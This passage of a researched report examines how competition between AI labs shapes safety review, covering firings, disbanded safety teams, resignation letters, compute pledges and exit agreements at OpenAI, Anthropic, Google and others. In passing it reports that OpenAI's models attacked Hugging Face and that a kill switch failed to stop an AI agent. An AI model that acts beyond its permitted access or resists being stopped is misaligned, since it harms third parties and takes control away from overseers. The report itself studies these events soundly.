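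OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. The researchers' letter does not mention the disappearing messages, which people use both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy. From these incomplete accounts, an outsider cannot tell whether the company punished a leak or used one as a pretext.

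The dispute shows how competition can obstruct safety review by making model designs secret. Reviewers want to discuss a risky design with outside experts, and the company wants to keep it from rivals. Anthropic had just agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, but it also told its employees not to share model architectures. But companies also guard designs against spies. Free Press Journal notes that police had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

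The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot. The effect on staff is harder to observe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of Congress asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

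OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which summarizes a report by The Information, describes him as an ally of Sutskever, so the earlier struggle over Altman may also have contributed to his dismissal.

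### Where safety and ethics teams went

Companies have closed, split or moved at least eight safety and ethics teams since 2023. The Next Web lists several at OpenAI, beginning with Superalignment, which the company had promised a fifth of its computing power.

| Date | Team | Where its work went |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft: ethics and society | Office of Responsible AI and product groups |
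| November 2023 | Meta: Responsible AI | Mostly the generative AI product group |
| January 2024 | Google: Responsible Innovation | Split, with some work going to trust and safety |
| May 2024 | OpenAI: Superalignment | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI: AGI Readiness | Other teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: Mission Alignment | Other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: Preparedness | Specialists within existing teams (OpenAI denies closing it) |
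| 2026 | Google DeepMind: AI responsibility | Google's global affairs department |

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives two accounts of what happened to that team, called Preparedness. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work among existing teams, a change the company presented as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the specialists on each danger all reported to its head of safety. The newspaper and the company agree on much of the arrangement but disagree on whether to call it a closure.

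Moving reviewers into product or research teams could make them more effective, because they can object before training starts instead of shortly before launch. When Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems and OpenAI merged safety with research, the promised benefit was a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. But the reviewer may then work for the person whose launch depends on the result of the review.

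Google, by contrast, is moving reviewers away from developers. A team of 90 people is being transferred from DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its models, to a department that handles policy and public affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports worries that the team will lose access, independence and the ability to spot threats. So a company can expect criticism whether it places reviewers close to developers or far away. It matters more whether someone outside the product team can still get a release stopped, and a list of reorganisations does not show that.

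Such a list also does not measure how much review a company does in total, because companies create teams and hire reviewers too, usually with less publicity. But some teams soon closed or changed leaders. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the first head of its Preparedness team to work on AI reasoning, and his successor left the role the following year.

### Frimpong's account of ethics suppression

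Frimpong's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft is an attempt to find a common pattern in conflicts like these. He proposes five mechanisms by which ethics review loses influence:

- Reviewers cannot escalate an objection to someone with the power to act on it.
- Development cycles leave too little time for a proper review.
- Strategic priorities such as speed and market share push ethical concerns aside.
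- Responsibility is scattered among engineering, legal, policy and product teams.
- The company displays its ethics work publicly but gives it little authority internally.

The list offers useful questions to ask about a dispute. At Google in 2023, for example, the reviewers had a formal process and could write an assessment, but they could not decide on the launch or control what senior leaders read. But the mechanisms overlap. A team that cannot escalate an objection will usually also have visibility without authority, so finding both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence. Strategic priorities are also closer to the cause of the problem than a separate mechanism.

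Frimpong distinguishes suppression from ethics washing by power rather than sincerity, and this distinction can be tested. An ethics body that exists for show should always be weak, while one suppressed by competition should lose influence as rivals get closer and perhaps regain it when they fall behind. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how often the same body changed decisions before and after competition increased.

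Frimpong selected four companies that already had documented controversies and faced strong competition, and then found both in all four. Without a company under little competitive pressure for comparison, he cannot show that ethics review does better there. He worked alone, so nobody checked whether a second person would classify the documents the same way. He acknowledges this subjectivity and the lack of internal records, and says he is developing a theory rather than estimating how common suppression is.

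Some of his evidence is also weaker than these limits suggest. He links the restructuring of Google's Responsible Innovation teams to intensifying competition, but the article he cites is from 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. He relies partly on a 2018 book for concerns about Meta's open models, though the first Llama model came out five years later. In his Microsoft case, he finds little visible conflict and does not mention the closure of the ethics and society team, which would have supported his argument better than anything he includes.

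Microsoft's team comes closest to providing the comparison he needs, because its size is known at three dates. It had about 30 people in 2020, seven in October 2022 and none in March 2023. But headcount is only a rough guide to influence, since a small team can achieve more than a large one if executives listen to it more.

### How deviance becomes normal

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how safety review can fail without anyone overriding a reviewer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until a fault that should have caused alarm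 became routine.

Four mechanisms produce this drift. Pressure to keep to a schedule makes safety work look like an obstacle. A run of successes makes people falsely confident, because a dangerous practice may fail only once in many attempts. Information about risk stays in one part of the organisation, often because of ordinary division of labour rather than concealment. Finally, outside overseers grow too close to the organisation they should check. Barkett and colleagues illustrate the last mechanism with the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

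Managers can get false assurance from skipping a test and seeing no harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that skipping it raises the chance of a disaster to 5% per release. The chance of ten releases without a disaster is still about 60%, so managers who skip the test each time will probably see nothing go wrong, and they may honestly conclude that it was unnecessary.

A collection of public disputes will reveal the suppression of objections far more readily than the normalisation of risky practices. Someone whose objection is suppressed knows that they lost an argument and may tell a journalist, but once a risky practice becomes normal, the reviewers themselves may approve it, leaving no dispute to report. One can also follow the other. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers objected because of the cold, but by then managers expected them to prove that flying was unsafe.

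Barkett and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has already shifted in the same way at AI laboratories. They mainly cite works about racing in general, including the formal model by Armstrong and colleagues, and no records of how laboratories approve releases. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for proving a serious security alert false is one counterexample, because it puts the burden on the people who want to continue. But the company introduced the limit only after the attack on Hugging Face, so the limit fits the historical pattern of learning from an accident.

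The historical cases have the same weakness as Frimpong's, because all of them ended in disaster. They show how normalisation works, but not how often organisations under similar pressure drift without an accident or correct themselves in time. Barkett and colleagues concede this, and they also acknowledge that AI developers are far more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing was. They point out that departures of safety staff and revisions of safety policies are just as consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions as with drift.

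A researcher could test whether a company is learning or drifting by coding each change to its safety policy as stricter or looser, then comparing the dates of the changes with those of safety discoveries and competitive events. Changes should follow new information about danger if the company is learning, and should follow rivals' moves and become more permissive if it is drifting.

Applied roughly to frontier labs, the test gives mixed results. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its models attacked Hugging Face, which looks like learning. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and justified this mainly by competition, which looks more like drift, although the company announced the change openly. The test is also flawed because a rival's accident is both a competitive event and a safety discovery. Amodei, for example, cited the incidents at OpenAI when he called for slower development.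 A researcher would need a separate category for such events, or they could count as evidence for either explanation.

### What set off the disputes, and where competition mattered

The disputes over Gebru's paper, the 2024 leaks and the October 2026 dismissals began or sharpened when safety or ethics staff wanted to share their work outside the company, or when managers suspected they already had. This was a more common trigger than a rival's launch. Toner's paper caused friction for a similar reason. Haste was central to the disputes over Bard and Microsoft's ethics team, and a new source of revenue prompted those over adult content and military work.

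The evidence that competition mattered varies a good deal:

| Case | Evidence about competition | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Mitchell, 2020–21 | OpenAI's recent release of GPT-3 | Plausible only |
| Character.AI, 2021 | Founders left and released a chatbot themselves | Shown that a new firm got round Google's caution |
| Microsoft's ethics team, 2022–23 | Recording of an executive | Shown for haste; rivals inferred |
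| Bard, 2023 | "Code red" and unnamed employees | Probable |
| Altman, 2023 | Microsoft's offer to hire staff | Shown for his return, not for his removal |
| Adult content, 2025–26 | Grok's earlier offer and OpenAI's losses | Plausible only |
| Military contracts, 2026 | OpenAI's agreement within hours | Shown for the customer's choice, not for weaker limits |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Secrecy about model designs | Shown for the secrecy, not for the reason for dismissal |

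Even in the best-documented cases, competition explains only part of what happened. In recorded remarks, Montgomery explained why Microsoft moved people out of its ethics team, but the remarks do not show that any product became more harmful as a result. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave OpenAI credible, but many employees may have made it because they thought the board had treated Altman unfairly.

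Character.AI is the only small developer among these cases, and its history became public through lawsuits rather than complaints from its reviewers. A company that intends from the start to release a product quickly may never hire anyone who would object.

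## Accounts of researchers who resigned

Some employees who object to their company's conduct resign and publish their reasons. They sign their statements, unlike the unnamed sources behind much of the reporting on Bard and on OpenAI's internal disputes, so readers can check what jobs they held and judge how much they could have seen. They are a small, self-selected group, and most published short letters or essays without supporting documents.

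| Person, company and date | Role and length of service | What they saw themselves | What they blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Newton-Rex, Stability AI, November 2023 | Head of audio, under two years | The company's position on copyright | A mistaken view of "fair use" |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-head of Superalignment, over three years | His team's shortage of computing power | Priority given to products |
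| Steven Adler, OpenAI, left November 2024 | Safety researcher, four years | Tests for dangerous abilities | The race between labs |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher, two years | Work on pricing and early safety policies | Advertising revenue |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research, two years | "Pressures" he did not describe | Nothing specific |
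| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Training researcher, three years at OpenAI and Anthropic | Colleagues' attitudes at both companies | The race between labs |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Head of safety transparency, three and a half years | Safety reports for 12 launches | Company culture |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic, left about August 2026 | Head of a research infrastructure team, nearly two years | Reluctance to risk falling behind | Anthropic's wish to lead for the sake of safety |

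Adler, Coxon and Zarkesh blamed the race most directly, but none of them described a particular review that a rival's launch cut short. Leike and Robinson wrote more about how safety work was done, and they blamed products and culture.

### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. When Leike resigned, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

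The complaint about computing power should be the easiest to check. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Days after Leike left, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people in reporting that the team had never come close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. In 2026, The New Yorker put the team's real share at 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, again citing people who had worked on or with the team.

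These reports don't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and 30,000 a year later. A fifth of the original stock is 2,000 chips. If the team was entitled to all of them from the start, it should have had 6.7% of the larger stock after a year. If the company could hand them over in four yearly instalments, it needed to provide only 500 in the first year, or 1.7% of the larger stock. Researchers who expected a fifth of the company's current computing power would have felt cheated in either case.

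OpenAI closed the team less than a year into the four-year period. In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". That version is easier to meet, depending on what counts as a safety effort. For example, OpenAI's expanded monitoring in 2026 uses about a sixth of the computing power wherever it applies. A company that counted such monitoring could get most of the way to 20% without giving its safety researchers any more computing power.

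Altman has defended changing his commitments in general. In a profile summarised by The Decoder, he said that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but that AI changes extremely quickly. The speed of change is a fair reason to revise a research budget, but a weaker reason for leaving outsiders unable to tell whether the company kept to the old one.

Other members of OpenAI's safety staff had similar complaints. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that William Saunders, who worked on Superalignment and left after three years, said he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI". Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that people who focused on the safety of advanced AI were "increasingly marginalized". He also said it felt to him as though Altman and Brockman were consolidating power, but that he had no access to events behind the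 scenes when Altman returned in 2023.

It is unclear how much competition contributed to Superalignment's shortage of chips. ChatGPT's customers and the teams training new models needed the same chips, so giving any to Superalignment left fewer for commercial work. But managers may also have doubted that the team's research would work. Determining the role of competition would require seeing the refused requests and the reasons managers gave for refusing them.

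### Objections to particular products

Newton-Rex is the only person in the table who left a smaller developer. He ran the audio team at Stability AI, a London company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned because the company had told the US Copyright Office that training generative models on copyrighted work was "fair use", a use that American law allows without the owner's permission. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, thanked him, said the discussion was important and linked to the company's submission.

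Both sides of this dispute had published their positions, so the facts were public. They disagreed about law and ethics. Newton-Rex argued that AI companies were using creators' work without consent to build products that compete with those creators. He did not say that rivals had forced Stability AI into its position, and he praised many colleagues as thoughtful about the problem.

His team had trained Stable Audio, a music generator, on about 800,000 licensed audio files and shared revenue with the owners. Suno, a competing startup, later acknowledged in court that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, presumably including some that belonged to the major record companies. A developer that asks permission for training data may therefore have to compete with far less of it.

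Hitzig, an economist and poet, resigned from OpenAI in the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that she had helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She did not consider advertising immoral and expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its rules, which included labelling them and keeping them from influencing answers. She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that a business built on advertising would give the company strong reasons to override those rules later.

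She based the prediction mainly on a comparison with Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and then weakened that control. She proposed alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users, or putting users' data under independent control. She wrote more about OpenAI's need for revenue than about its rivals. But that same month Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots, and promised to keep Claude free of it. Competition can therefore reward an ethical restriction, at least for a company that earns most of its money from business customers and gives up little by accepting the restriction.

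### Accounts without details

Sharma's letter drew more attention than almost any other, though he revealed less. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, where he had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*. He planned to study poetry and move back to the United Kingdom.

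One sentence in Sharma's resignation letter bears on competition. He wrote that within the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. The magazine took this as a hint that Anthropic might be departing from its principles to compete, but it also mocked the letter as vague. Sharma said he saw the same pressures in himself and throughout society, so he may have meant something much broader than competition.

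He left about two weeks before Anthropic loosened its promise to pause development. He may have known the change was coming, but he doesn't mention it in the quoted letter. According to Future Humanism, a minor website, Anthropic replied that he was neither head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The reply corrects headlines that exaggerated his job, but it doesn't address his remark about pressure.

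Former xAI employees, speaking anonymously, made much harsher accusations that same month. One told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company, and another said that Elon Musk wanted its Grok model to be more "unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. One also felt that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with its competitors. Musk replied on X that safety was everybody's job, not a separate department's.

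If Musk did regard safety measures as censorship, he would have had a reason to weaken them even without competitors. The complaint about catching up concerned the company's direction, and the report did not connect it to any particular safety decision. An outsider could test part of the accusation by counting xAI's full-time safety staff, but Musk's reply suggests he would not accept that number as a measure of the company's safety.

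### Robinson's objection to trial and error

Robinson led much of the writing that documents OpenAI's safety work. He helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Averaged over his whole time at the company, that is one launch every three and a half months. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believed necessary.

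Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI argues that real use reveals faults that tests miss, and that it is better to find them in today's models than in more powerful ones. Robinson thought the practice had become too dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. He also judged that an irreversible loss of control over AI would be much worse than a nuclear meltdown.

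Robinson asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. He also asked that nobody build significantly more capable systems until researchers have the new science needed to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. This second request could amount to a long pause, and a company that complied alone might fall far behind. The comparison with aviation is awkward because airlines learned many of their rules from crashes, but AI developers could still borrow those lessons without repeating the accidents.

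OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that the company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support the reply, but the summer and September pauses followed security incidents, which is the reactive approach Robinson criticised.

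In the passages newspapers quoted, he blamed the culture of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence, and did not name rivals as the cause. Business Today reported that he told readers they needed to look deeper than "specific rules or new laws". If he is right, OpenAI would probably still have hurried with fewer competitors. He had considered staying to push for a change in thinking, but found this nearly impossible because of the company's pace.

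### The argument from the race

Adler had worked on tests of dangerous abilities and on the control of AI agents. In January 2025 he wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him. He attributed it to the collective action problem from the formal models, in which rivals that cut corners push every lab to go faster. He hoped that labs would speak openly about the safety regulations needed to stop this. But he gave no example in his posts of OpenAI weakening a test in response to a rival, so they are mainly evidence that an experienced safety researcher found the theory convincing.

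Adler later gave more first-hand detail in a New York Times essay about OpenAI's plans for adult content. He wrote that in 2021 his team found that a text-based game running on OpenAI's technology was drawing users into sexual fantasies, some of which involved children. OpenAI then decided not to allow erotica. Adler argued that before reversing that decision, the company should publish evidence that it had dealt with the dangers, rather than ask people to take its word.

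Coxon researched how to train models at Anthropic. He left before his shares had vested and announced his resignation on 7 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) grouped his departure with earlier high-profile resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). By his account, they believed that no rival would be as responsible as they were, and that their company therefore had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely.

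Two senior Anthropic researchers who kept their jobs supported parts of this account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as its developers intend. Stanciuc (2026) also reported this concession in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

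Marks's comment is some of the best testimony about competition because he had not resigned and had little to gain by embarrassing his employer. It reduces the worry that only disillusioned former employees see things this way. However, he was explaining why companies build powerful AI at all, and a company that builds it because of competition can still review each model properly.

Robinson's and Coxon's accounts suggest that culture is not the whole explanation. Robinson described OpenAI as optimistic about solving problems as they arise, while Coxon described Anthropic as full of people who think something terrible might happen. Yet both said their companies were moving too fast. The cause may be something the companies share, and competition is an obvious candidate. But they also share investors, former colleagues and a city, so this evidence is only suggestive.

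### Whether trying to stay ahead for safety's sake speeds up the race

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led an internal infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) extended the argument about rivals. He wrote that he believed the company's founders and staff were sincere, and that their sincerity was part of the problem. He argued that altruistic people who think their company is the most responsible one have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

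He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would make a decision that might leave it behind. He described a gradual change in strategy, in which the company was at first unsure whether to do research on more capable models, then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable.

Anthropic's own publications support the early part of this history. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. By 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Anthropic was repeatedly releasing the industry's most powerful models.

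Zarkesh gave two examples of safety policies that he said competition had undermined. One was the loosened promise to pause. The other was Anthropic's decision, later reversed, to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store a business customer's data. Stored data presumably makes misuse easier to detect, but many customers have good reasons to want their data deleted, so the reversal could have strengthened privacy even if it weakened safety.

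Anthropic argues that it should stay at the frontier because researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, governments listen to companies with leading products, and less careful companies would lead if it stepped back. Amodei says that safety methods also spread from a leading company to others, as part of what he calls a "race to the top."

An invented example shows when each side would be right. Suppose that without Anthropic, the lab that wins the race has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic takes part, it has a one-in-three chance of winning, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Its participation reduces the overall risk from 30% to about 23% if nothing else changes. But if the extra rivalry makes every lab hurry, and this adds more than about 7 percentage points to each lab's risk, Anthropic's participation does more harm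 than good.

The answer depends heavily on how careless Anthropic's rivals are. If their risk is really 16%, Anthropic's presence does harm once the extra haste adds more than 2 points. Anthropic has less reason to race if its rivals are careful, so Zarkesh worries that it has an institutional motive to think badly of OpenAI. But if the rivals' risk starts at 30% and Anthropic's example lowers it by 5 points through a race to the top, the break-even point rises from about 7 points to 10.

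Nobody has measured these quantities, but some events are relevant. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 did not prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and others. All of this favours Anthropic's case, though OpenAI may have acted for its own reasons, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

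Other evidence supports Zarkesh. Google's "code red" after ChatGPT suggests that a strong product can make a rival hurry, and Claude can probably do the same. He also argued that Anthropic speeds up Chinese developers through distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. However, without Claude those developers might have copied another American model, and Anthropic's researchers would presumably have worked for another lab.

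The size of the effect on rivals is therefore the weakest part of his argument. In Gan's model, rivals respond only weakly when one of three labs almost stops its capability research. This gives some support to the claim that each lab's speed pushes the others, but it also means most of the race would continue without Anthropic.

### Zarkesh's hopes for cooperation

Zarkesh wants the labs to trust one another enough to agree on a common pace. He called OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures an olive branch, because OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. OpenAI also called on others to publish theirs, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*. In the later part of his letter, which IT之家 summarised, Zarkesh urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more. He objected that Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's disclosure in one sentence.

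The disclosure may deserve less enthusiasm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from newer techniques, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. OpenAI based the figures on its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Altman and Brockman proposed limits but no mechanism to enforce them. Zarkesh acknowledged that OpenAI might expect a rule based on perplexity to help it compete, and that perplexity is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do.

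He formed many of his views after he left, in hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, safety researchers and journalists. The conversations gave him perspectives he had missed, and he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. But employees of other labs have reasons to present their companies as cooperative, so the conversations may have replaced one bias with another.

Anthropic's recent decisions count against the strongest version of his complaint, that the company never accepts the risk of falling behind. He credits it with real sacrifices that carried this risk, including delaying its next model and moving capabilities researchers to safety work.

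### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The accounts agree most clearly about motives at Anthropic. Coxon, Marks and Zarkesh all describe colleagues who take the dangers seriously and keep building partly because they distrust their rivals. The three had different jobs, and Marks still worked for the company. Anthropic gave much the same reason in writing when it loosened its promise to pause. It is therefore fairly safe to say that competition influences what Anthropic chooses to build.

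Leike's complaint about chips matches what unnamed people told two magazines. But these accounts are not fully independent, because Leike and the unnamed people had all worked on or near the same small team, and he may have been one of them. A record of the team's monthly chip allocation would be much better evidence than another interview.

The accounts' shared view of the danger itself is an opinion rather than a fact. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is his own judgement. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. People who join a safety team are probably already more worried than most of their profession, and they read many of the same authors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

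Coxon and Zarkesh disagree about OpenAI. Coxon thought its staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Zarkesh saw Anthropic's competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. Coxon's view should carry more weight for the period when he worked at OpenAI, since Zarkesh had not worked there. But Coxon had since moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI's staff may have become more worried after the incidents of summer 2026. The share of employees who signed the letter on pacing in July was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, which is consistent with Coxon's account but does not prove it.

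The researchers who resigned also want different remedies. Adler asked for regulation, Robinson for a different culture and better science, and Zarkesh for trust between companies. Regulation would help most if competition is the main problem, because it could bind every lab at once. It would help less with overconfidence, because an optimistic manager can follow a rule and still underestimate a danger it does not cover.

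The researchers' colleagues did not necessarily agree with them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* took the staff revolt of 2023 as evidence that many employees preferred an ordinary, fast-growing startup to slow and cautious development. These employees also had shares that stood to become very valuable if the company kept growing.

### Where leavers go

Critics point out that many people who leave an AI company over safety join a competitor and help it advance. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to focus on alignment, followed that August. Coxon had made the same move before he resigned from Anthropic.

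Of the eight people in the table, however, only Leike is known to have gone straight to another frontier lab. Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI models trained with creators' consent. Adler writes independently about AI safety, and Robinson left to press for change from outside. People who publicly criticise the whole industry may not want to stay in it, and some employers may hesitate to hire them. Those who leave more quietly may be more likely to stay. PC Gamer named three people who had left Anthropic shortly before Sharma, and all three seemed to be staying in or near the AI industry. One of them, the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, became head of preparedness at OpenAI.

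When a reviewer leaves a careless company for a careful one, the total amount of safety work may stay the same, but the danger could still rise because the company that needed the reviewer more has lost them. Scandinaro's move in the opposite direction might therefore have done more good than a move to Anthropic would have, if OpenAI gave him enough authority.

Some researchers who resigned founded competing companies. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety, and they founded Anthropic, which became its closest rival. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build superintelligence without selling other products first. Researchers who resign over safety can therefore add to the competition that others complain about when they resign later.

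Others leave the industry to speak more freely. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he said he was leaving mainly because independence would give him more freedom. He later founded an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI developers.

No one appears to have systematically recorded how many safety staff left each company, why they left and where they went. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, which depends on whom he counted and doesn't include people OpenAI hired afterwards.

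The 2025 *State of Talent Report* from the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic also had the highest retention of the leading labs, with 80% of employees still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. But the figures cover engineers and other staff in general, who may move for pay, promotion or a growing company's shares, so they cannot show how many left because of weak safety review.

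### Why small companies produce few public resignations

Newton-Rex's resignation from Stability AI is almost the only well-known case from a smaller developer, and the company was already famous when he left. This does not show that people in small companies object less often, because their resignations may get less press coverage. If 1% of staff resigned on principle each year at a frontier lab with 5,000 employees and at 200 startups with 15 employees each, the lab would have 50 such resignations and the startups 30 in total. If journalists reported one in ten from the lab but only one in a hundred from the startups, the public would hear of five cases at the lab and, in most years, none at the startups.

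Many startups also have no reviewer who could resign when managers ignore a report. A worried engineer may leave saying only that they want a new job, and a founder who cuts corners is unlikely to resign in protest.

Even when a startup employee speaks out, the story may be hard to check. Former staff of a frontier lab can point to a published framework or system card and to colleagues whom journalists already know. An engineer who leaves a 12-person company may have only private messages to support an account that the founder disputes. At a company that small, even criticism that names no one can identify the people involved, which may discourage someone who still needs a reference.

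Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing startups at random and contacting everyone who left in the past two years, whether or not they had complained. They could ask what tests the company had planned, which ones it dropped and what reason the founder gave. Asking former staff at frontier labs the same questions would give a fairer comparison than relying on published letters.

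## How contracts, money and law shape what staff say

Whether staff speak publicly about safety and ethics reviews, and in how much detail, depends partly on the agreements they have signed, the equity they own and where they hope to work next. An engineer who leaves a startup and says nothing may have seen reviews just as hurried as those seen by a researcher who publishes a resignation letter. Public statements are therefore not a representative sample of what staff know.

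### Confidentiality and OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally promise confidentiality when they join an AI developer, and the duty continues after they leave. It protects trade secrets such as model designs and can cover test results and launch plans. A former employee can usually call the company reckless, but may risk a lawsuit by publishing an email in which a manager cut a test short. This may be why the researchers who resigned wrote at length about the race between developers but said very little about particular reviews, though some may have had no example to give.

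A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement, because it forbids even criticism that reveals no secret. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong one. They could not admit that it existed, according to the passage that Futurism quoted. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares, which they had already earned. People who quit expect to lose unvested shares, but Business Insider reported that a Californian employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested ones "egregious and unusual".

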